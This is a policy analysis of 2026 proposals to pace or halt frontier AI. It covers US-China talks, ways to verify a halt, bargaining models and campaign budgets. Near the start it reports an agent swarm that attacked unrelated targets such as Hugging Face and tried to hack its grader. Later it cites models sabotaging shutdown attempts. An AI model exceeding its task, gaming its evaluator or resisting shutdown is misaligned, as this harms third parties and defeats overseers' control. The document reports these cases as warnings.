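The agents belonged to OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of them attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the grader, the program that scored its performance. The incident is named after one of the victims, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

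The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more skilled swarm behaving the same way might hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months earlier. MIRI thinks a near miss might suddenly create the will for a halt, and this attack was a mild near miss.

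On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that many senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces Coxon's first post, which by then had 172 million views.

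### Amodei's three steps and four levels

Amodei published his essay on September 12, four days after the resignation. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now he thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

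Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

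For the last step, he describes four levels of agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists them from most to least feasible. The last column below adds what inspectors would need to find out.

| Level | What governments would agree | What inspectors would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans | Nobody uses AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Whether models refuse such requests and whether any secret program ignores the ban |
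| Testing | Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release | Whether the released model is the one that passed |
| Speed limit | AI systems improve their successors only at a limited rate | Which models do AI research and how fast it advances |
| Full pacing or a pause | Governments substantially limit all AI progress | How much training takes place or, in a complete stop, whether the chips are off |

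The order of Amodei's levels follows how much countries would give up more closely than how hard compliance would be to check. A ban on AI-made biological weapons comes first, even though such bans are hard to verify and the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for years. A power meter can confirm that a declared data center is switched off, yet a pause comes last. Amodei recommends the speed limit partly because it "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", which is an argument about political will. But he also says that governments must take verification seriously, and his fourth level includes partial limits, which would be much harder to check than a shutdown.

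### What the company heads meant by a slowdown

Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other industry leaders also said that AI development needed to slow down. Altman called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules.

Altman's slowdown is milder than Amodei's. He expects progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring AI systems and documenting the case that each one is safe take time and money. Companies would slow down as a side effect of being careful, without anyone having to set a limit on the pace. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits. Neither man proposed to stop building more capable models, so their agreement is weak evidence of support for a halt.

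Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that an antitrust waiver would let a few powerful companies in one country write the rules for everyone. His objection applies less to a halt agreed by governments, because no company would gain the right to decide how fast its competitors could advance.

The company heads did make some sacrifices. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors meanwhile, so the delay did not mean it would lack money for development.

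### Trump's response

The administration had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank). Trump also resisted a slowdown, saying at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

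On September 29, Trump brought leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

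The accord took up Amodei's first step, letting outsiders watch the companies' work, but not his second, slowing that work. Basu notes that the accord's vague reference to future laws leaves room for tougher rules. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails in the White House, the accord could make legal limits less likely because the administration could consider the problem solved.

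On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi also agreed to the new term. When American officials speak of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, they therefore mean talks about AI in general. The name is not evidence that the two governments have started negotiating over AI that exceeds the best humans.

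### From the state visit to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced two results: a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

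Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China afterwards called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which suggests that it was not looking for a way to stop AI.

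The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm like OpenAI's attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the attack for an American military operation, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But the channel would do little to verify a halt, because each government decides what to report, and a government that was cheating would not report its own forbidden training run. Two months later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

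Bessent set out the American agenda for the dialogue on November 10. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. This is close to Amodei's second level, except that exchanging advice about tests does not oblige anyone to run them.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat talks that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

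The main result on AI was the agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent presented the agreement as one of the trip's big achievements and said US–China competition for AI supremacy would not affect it. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

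It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was held as a separate meeting. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, but neither his reported remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a separate round. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year.

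Xi's position is harder to read than Trump's. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. In it, Xi asks the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. An alignment pessimist would say that only a halt can achieve this, but Xi did not draw that conclusion, and the account contains no offer to limit Chinese development. His statements are as consistent with wanting only a hotline as with being open to a halt.

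Trump was clearer. He told the other leaders at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). A halt enforced by international inspectors would be a form of that regulation.

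### What the polls say about a halt

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, which gives politicians a reason to support some kind of restraint. An AI executive told Huamani and Chan that senators from both parties had begun to propose oversight within days of the company heads' statements.

The poll cannot show how many people want a halt. Sam Altman and the staff of MIRI could all truthfully answer that AI is developing too fast, though Altman wants a little more caution and MIRI wants development to stop for decades. Assuming everyone who wants a halt is among the 64% of adults who gave that answer, support for a halt is at most 64%, and a majority of adults would favor one only if more than 78% of that group did.

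Some respondents would change their minds if they heard that a halt meant giving up better medical AI or letting foreign inspectors into American companies. Others might support a halt more if they heard that China would stop too. Pollsters could learn much more by describing a specific halt, including its drawbacks and China's obligations, and asking people whether they would vote against a senator who rejected it.

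One poll in October also does not show whether the events of September changed anyone's mind. That would require an earlier poll for comparison, and the attention Coxon's resignation received is a poor substitute. The first post received about 800,000 likes, or one for every 215 views, from people all over the world who gave up nothing by clicking. This shows that an insider's warning can reach a huge audience, which matters to campaigners, but not how many people the warning persuaded.

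### Amodei's 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, and pacing.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It will also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

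In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had compared the first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that Anthropic's promise would gain only 84 days, even if humans keep control for six more generations of models and all progress stops during each wait.

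The true gain would probably be smaller still, because researchers could continue working with the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a company that waits w days before using it loses only

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

The table gives the total delay over Häggström's six generations. The speedups are invented. The last row uses the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August.

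| Wait after each model | All work stops | New model doubles the speed of research | New model adds 20% to the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |
| 270 days | 1,620 days | 810 days | 270 days |

Amodei hoped in September to gain a year or two. If work continues with older models, even a 90-day wait falls short of that unless each new model more than doubles the speed of research. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress reflects several generations of models, so a single new model probably adds less. A wait would have to last many months to gain the time Amodei wants, which may be why he would let the agency extend it. The wait would also give evaluators time to study each new model before the company relied on it, a benefit that Häggström's calculation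 leaves out.

Investors did not treat Anthropic's measures as a serious sacrifice. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices can move for many reasons. Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

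The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can build advanced AI safely. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. Only the first reason depends on what China does, so he would still have the other two even if inspectors could prove that China had stopped.

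This fits poorly with Anthropic's conditional offer in June to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. A week after the second essay, Amodei sounded more open to a halt. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but that he doubted it would last. Better verification could make a halt last longer by catching cheating early, though it could not stop a new president from withdrawing. Amodei seems to prefer a slowdown but is somewhat open to a joint halt, which is more than Trump has offered but much less than alignment pessimists want.

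### The reasons leaders gave

Company heads became more willing in the autumn to accept oversight and small delays. A modest slowdown law may also have become easier to pass, since two of the leading companies now support federal rules. The US and Chinese governments' willingness to limit AI development grew very little, if at all. They agreed to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans in charge of major military operations, but neither promise slows AI training.

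In these public statements, nobody with the power to commit either country cited verification as the reason for refusing. Trump spoke of American leadership and the harm regulation would do to the industry. Xi neither proposed a limit nor explained why China would not accept one. Amodei raised the difficulty of verifying compliance, but he can commit only his own company.

Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" comes closest to an exception, because it is ambiguous. He may have meant that Beijing would refuse to sign, a problem verification would not solve, or that it would sign and cheat, which verification is supposed to address. Either way, his later insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that he sees a benefit in being ahead that the US would lose in a halt, even if China complied.

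The leaders' silence about verification is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had given them a draft agreement. American and Soviet officials argued about the number of inspections only after they had begun negotiating a test ban. A president who opposes any international regulation has no reason to ask how inspectors would count chips. If Trump or a successor changed their mind, objections to verification, some of them sincere, might appear within weeks.

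Trump could easily find out more by asking Xi whether China would pause if the United States did. The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Xi refused, that would be some evidence for Bessent's claim. If he agreed, the Americans would have to decide whether they wanted a halt themselves. Their ability to check that China was keeping its word would matter only after that.

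## What Washington and Beijing would want from a verifiable deal

Verification is useful only if there is a bargain that both countries want. The United States and China have some common interests in AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published the conclusions of an unofficial dialogue in which both delegations recognized that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". The incident channel that came out of the September summit serves one of these interests. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal as covering AI incidents that threaten national security.

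Incident alerts don't change either country's position in the AI race, but an agreement to announce large training runs in advance would require more of both. War on the Rocks lists three conditions under which both might want such an agreement: they expect development to continue, neither thinks a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the value of secrecy. The US government may not meet the second condition. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

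### Who would be ahead during a halt

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A halt at today's capabilities would preserve that gap, so Beijing would promise to stay behind and Washington would give up the chance to pull further ahead. In return, both would gain time to learn how to control AI. The Center for American Progress considers that time scarcer than chips, energy or capital.

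If the halt covered training but not chip manufacturing, China could use it to catch up in hardware, especially once its memory shortage eases. Chinese models would stay seven months behind, but if the halt collapsed, China would resume training with much more computing power than it has now.

Gan calculates that a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, because 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries would not pay for that much monitoring, because the pause is worth its cost only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that minimum would fall to about 3.4 months and the pause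 could begin.

Parity would therefore make a halt easier for China to accept and harder for inspectors to police. The United States could avoid the policing problem by insisting that chip factories stop too, but that would freeze China's disadvantage in hardware as well as in models.

### How much danger would make a deal possible

Gan's payoffs also show when two rivals could agree on terms. A country values an outcome at its chance of survival times (1 + 4 × its share of control over advanced AI), where 1 is the value of surviving and 4 is the added value of complete control. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and this version of the formula leaves out the costs of developing AI and of pausing.

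Suppose a halt carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both countries race, the United States expects to end up with 80% of the control and China expects 50%. These add up to more than 100% because each side is optimistic about its own chances. A country accepts a halt if

0.9 × (1 + 4h) ≥ (1 − r) × (1 + 4e),

where h is its share of control under the halt, e is the share it expects from racing, and r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.

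| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 130% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 40% | 45% | 25% | 70% |

If racing is no more dangerous than halting, no division of control satisfies both countries, even with perfect verification. At a 25% risk from racing, exactly one division works. At 40%, many divisions work, and both countries would accept a halt that left China with 30% of control.

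The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If only China believed in the 40% risk, it would settle for 25%, but the United States would still demand 80%, and there would be no deal. If only the United States believed in it, the demands would be 45% and 50%, which leaves a little room for a deal. With these numbers, persuading Washington helps more, because it expects to win the race and so demands the most.

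### Salib's threat to throttle trade

Salib and co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they think the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat is meant to make refusing the deal worse for China.

In the example above, with a 25% risk of catastrophe, China values the race at 2.25 and a halt with a 30% share at 1.98. A threat that made refusal 0.27 worse for China would close the gap, as would a concession that raised China's share to 37.5%. Any larger concession would make the United States prefer the race. Salib and Goldstein's approach appeals to Washington because it requires no such concession.

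Threats can more easily get a country to sign a halt than to comply with it. In the two-state game, each country valued a halt at 6, and a 50% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. A country that signed under pressure might value the halt at only 4, and deterring it would take a 75% chance of detection. If the United States also threatened to restrict trade after a breach, lowering a caught cheater's payoff from 2 to −2, a 50% chance would again be enough. Washington would have to keep that threat credible for as long as the halt lasted, and it would still need evidence from inspectors to carry it out.

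Recent experience with pressure on China is discouraging. Yang (2026) reported in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* that analysts warned in July that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour the coming summit. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that tariffs failed because commercial links between the two countries were too entrenched. According to the same essay, the prospects are better for AI because only about two dozen laboratories across both countries work at the frontier and most have ties to the state. That is a reason to expect rules on AI to work, but it doesn't suggest that trade threats would produce them.

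Beijing may also be in less of a hurry than the threat assumes. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes a government that wants to strengthen its long-term position and is not looking for breakthroughs with Trump. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest. The reason is a suspicion, voiced by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A trade threat would confirm that suspicion.

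### What Chinese officials and scholars say about inspection

The Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that official Chinese statements on arms control offer principles, such as no first use of nuclear weapons, but no operational detail or commitments to verification. It adds that China's preference for universal rules makes it less willing to join smaller arrangements outside the United Nations. A halt negotiated by two countries would be such an arrangement.

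In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control since 2005. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, the Union of Concerned Scientists did not expect it to reveal much about the nuclear arsenal, and suggests that if China ended its long-standing secrecy, it could be moving away from its defensive posture. A country with fewer weapons can protect them by keeping its rival unsure how many it has and where they are. China has fewer AI chips than the United States and might want to keep them secret for the same reason.

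China does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civilian nuclear facilities alongside Chinese nuclear authorities. But those inspectors work for an international agency, and their visits reveal little about China's most valuable technology.

Chip monitoring has a worse history from Beijing's point of view. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American export controls grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development. American researchers proposed some of the methods that could verify a halt, such as confirming each chip's location, as ways to keep chips out of China. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether the chip register would outlast the halt, and who would then be using it.

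The Cold War example Americans like to cite in support of a deal can make Beijing warier of one. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor describes telling a Chinese counterpart how the superpowers slowly developed nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Some Chinese scholars are nevertheless arguing for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong points out that Cold War arms control used seismometers, satellites and on-site inspections because neither side trusted the other. For AI, Dong proposes tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing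 about a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

Dong also distrusts American safety standards. Dong writes that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong admits that Washington has a similar complaint, that a Chinese safety pledge offers little reassurance if nobody outside China can check it. Dong proposes that the two countries design the checks together.

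Dong's checks are for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so they would not by themselves establish that nobody was training a better one. They also avoid exposing weights and trade secrets, which fits Chatham House's claim that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. That objection would be a serious obstacle to putting foreign inspectors inside Chinese AI companies, but a much smaller one to putting power meters on idle data centers. Since many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, their secrets are more likely to be in their training methods and unreleased models.

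### A joint paper on verification

On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih and colleagues published a paper on US–China verification through the Safe AI Forum. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For instance, Xi's demand that AI always stay under human control is too vague for an inspector to test, but an inspector could test the claim that "no training run above 10^24 FLOP took place at these sites in the past three months."

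The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. These seem to correspond roughly to the resident inspectors, cryptographic proofs and network taps in earlier proposals. Combining them would make sense for the two countries because each relies on trust in something different. Inspectors must be honest, proofs must rest on sound mathematics and true inputs, and devices must do only what their makers claim.

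Shih and colleagues find that verification mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They also want research and development that both sides trust. Even an American monitoring device that worked well would be useless if Chinese engineers suspected that it contained a hidden transmitter. Engineers from both countries could build the device together, but each team would then know exactly how it detected cheating.

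The paper is about shared safety commitments and does not call for a halt, but it suggests that more capable AI may require more ambitious measures, which could include one. Its Chinese authors cannot speak for Xi, so their participation is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign. It does show that scholars in both countries can work on verification before their governments have agreed to any commitments.

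### The argument that Beijing would sign and cheat

China's government has been more eager than Trump's to advertise AI talks, and American skeptics see this eagerness as a warning sign. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that after the leaders met in Beijing in May, China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement.

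In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing would like a treaty for two reasons. The law would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. And because China is behind, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

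The first reason is a good argument against a treaty without verification, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The second mostly depends on the first, because China could not speed up during a halt unless it cheated or the halt did not cover chip production.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They note that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a halt, because large training runs are much easier to spot.

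They recommend denying China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and think the West could keep control of these inputs for five to ten years. But they also describe how badly the current controls leak. If the United States cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will have trouble withholding them too. Denial can work with more leaks than a halt can, because it only has to keep China behind. But it works for a limited time, and after ten years China might have its own chip industry and no agreement restraining it.

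The Treaty of Versailles is better evidence about political will than about verification. The other parties already knew that Germany was violating the treaty's arms limits, so they would have learned nothing new from better inspections. They lacked the will to enforce the limits.

Dodge and Hochberg would probably oppose a halt even if inspectors could verify it. They want the United States to move "as quickly as possible" to stay ahead in AI weapons. But they also cite experiments where AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which an alignment pessimist would take as a reason to stop.

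### Cheating that Beijing does not order

The Chinese government could also sign in good faith and still fail to control its own officials and companies. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced in each country by regulators with some independence from politicians. That design fits China poorly, because regulators there answer to the party leadership and local officials often have strong reasons to protect successful companies.

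During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors. Enforcement improved when Beijing bypassed these governments and sent its own inspection teams. A province that had attracted a leading AI laboratory might similarly delay inspectors or alter its records before they arrived.

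If local officials in China hid a cluster from Beijing, American officials who found it would probably assume that Beijing had ordered it. Verification could help Beijing by revealing what local officials were hiding. The two countries could also agree not to count an unauthorized site as a treaty violation if the government quickly closes it and lets inspectors confirm the closure. That rule would tempt a government to blame its own secret projects on local officials, so the exemption would have to end after a few cases.

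Beijing's interest in complying could also fade. While China depends on foreign chips, other countries can punish it for withdrawing from a halt. Once it can make enough of its own, it has less to lose by withdrawing.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that either government would get as far as negotiating details. It cites the deadlock between the two powers, international bodies with no means of enforcement, and regulators who lack the computers and expertise to evaluate AI models themselves. It adds that states cannot agree on limits without a shared assessment of the danger. A durable system may therefore emerge only in a crisis, when leaders clearly have more to lose from inaction than from coordination.

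A crisis would make both governments willing to halt only if they drew the same lesson from it. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might decide that it needed stronger AI of its own for defense, perhaps because it could not tell whether the damage was an accident or an attack. Joint verification research would help a little, since technical experts who already knew one another could examine the evidence together.

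Some specialists would accept less than a verifiable deal for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", describing it as modest and pragmatic. Steps that each country takes on its own require no inspectors from the other, but they cannot assure either country that the other has stopped developing advanced AI.

### Wagman's pact without trust

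Wagman agrees with the skeptics that the United States and China do not trust each other, but thinks they can make a deal anyway. They are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither benefits if AI systems copy themselves beyond anyone's control or help someone cause a biological disaster. Wagman proposes that they negotiate when to slow or stop AI development and leave its normal pace out of the deal.

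The two governments would agree on warning signs in advance. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is in each country's interest.

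Under a conditional pact, leaders give up nothing on the day they sign. That makes it easier to accept than an immediate halt, and it would commit them before a crisis in which each might suspect the other. But some of the warning signs have arguably appeared already. METR attributes most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI, and OpenAI's swarm of agents tried to hack the program that graded it. An alignment pessimist would say that the halt should start now. Governments that disagreed could set the thresholds too high to trigger a halt in time.

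Who is ahead also matters under the pact, because American companies will probably reach most of the thresholds first. If only the country that crosses a threshold has to pause, China can use that time to catch up, while if both have to pause together, China must stop while it is still behind.

Punishing violations would also be difficult. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, can put a country on a public list that makes banks wary of dealing with it. No one has similar leverage over the United States or China, so each would have to punish the other itself, probably through trade restrictions or by resuming the AI race.

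### Telling a worry from an excuse

An official who says that nobody could verify a halt may believe it, may be seeking better terms, or may oppose a halt and need a respectable reason. These motives are hard to tell apart because a government that fears cheating and one that wants an excuse will both demand more inspection than the other side wants to give. American objections to a nuclear test ban came both from people who feared cheating and from people who wanted an excuse.

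People within one government can also make the same argument for different reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some people who warn about China probably believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Some companies also benefit from a race, which brings them contracts and protects them from regulation, though they could still be right about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

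What governments do when circumstances change is better evidence than what they say.

| Event | Sincere worry | Bargaining position | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival asks which checks would be enough | Names a standard and keeps to it | Asks for too much, then settles | Names none, or raises it once someone meets it |
| Engineers solve the problem it complained about | Moves toward signing | Wants something else in return | Finds a new objection |
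| Scientists propose joint research on verification | Pays for it and takes part | Takes part if the rival does | Leaves it to others |
| The rival offers to open its own sites | Accepts and considers doing the same | Trades access for access | Looks for a reason to decline |

A single refusal to name a standard proves little. Suppose an observer starts out thinking a government is equally likely to be sincere, bargaining or making excuses. Suppose also that a sincere government would decline to name a standard 20% of the time, a bargaining one 40% and one making excuses 90%. If the government declines, the chance that it is making excuses rises from 33% to 60%. If engineers then solve its stated problem and it raises a new one, and the same percentages apply, the chance rises to about 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the history of the test ban is so informative, since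 American opponents of a ban had decades in which to change their objections.

Nobody has such a record for AI yet. In the published results of the autumn summits, neither government said what checks it would need before accepting a halt. Some of the tests in the table could begin without a treaty, since either government could fund joint verification research or publish the standard it wants.

Export controls could provide another test. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the United States as having to choose between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of its controls on chips and compute. Under the transactional approach, Washington could offer to relax some chip controls for permitted uses in return for an inspected halt. If Beijing refused that offer, fear of American containment would be a less convincing explanation. If Washington would not make the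 offer however thorough the inspections were, that would show that it values its lead more than an end to the race.

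## How groups that favor a halt divide work between verification and persuasion

Groups that campaign for a halt have small budgets and must choose between working on inspection and persuading politicians. Most spend almost everything on persuasion. MIRI, which drafted the treaty described earlier, is a partial exception because it also pays researchers to work out how states could enforce a halt. These choices are some evidence of what committed supporters think stands in the way of a halt, though money, skills and law also affect how the groups divide their work.

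### MIRI's change of strategy

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back that research while it reconsidered its strategy, then hired for communications and governance instead. It still supports a small amount of alignment research.

MIRI's governance team published a research agenda in 2025 that compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The United States could race to build it in a national project, governments could leave companies mostly alone, or countries could hold each other back with threats of sabotage. MIRI favors the fourth, which is to build an "Off Switch", its name for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. Governments would build it first and use it for a halt "if and when there is political will to do so".

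This order lets MIRI ask officials for chip monitoring before they agree that a halt is necessary. MIRI argues that even people who doubt its warnings about alignment should want the ability to halt AI development, for instance to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The employees' letter of July 2026 made a similar request, but MIRI says openly that it wants a halt.

MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and projected about $8 million for 2026: $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Outreach gets 58% of the 2026 budget excluding operations, and research gets 42%. Research includes most governance work and the remaining alignment work. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* also lists security at AI companies and domestic regulation among the team's goals, so verification probably receives well under 42%.

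MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI gave no headcount for its governance team, but projected staff costs are $2 million for outreach and $2.1 million for research, so similar numbers of people probably do each. The budgets differ mainly in other expenses. Outreach has another $1.2 million for programs, while research has only $0.2 million, enough to buy about six H100 chips. MIRI's researchers can write papers and draft agreements on that budget, but they cannot build and attack a large monitoring system.

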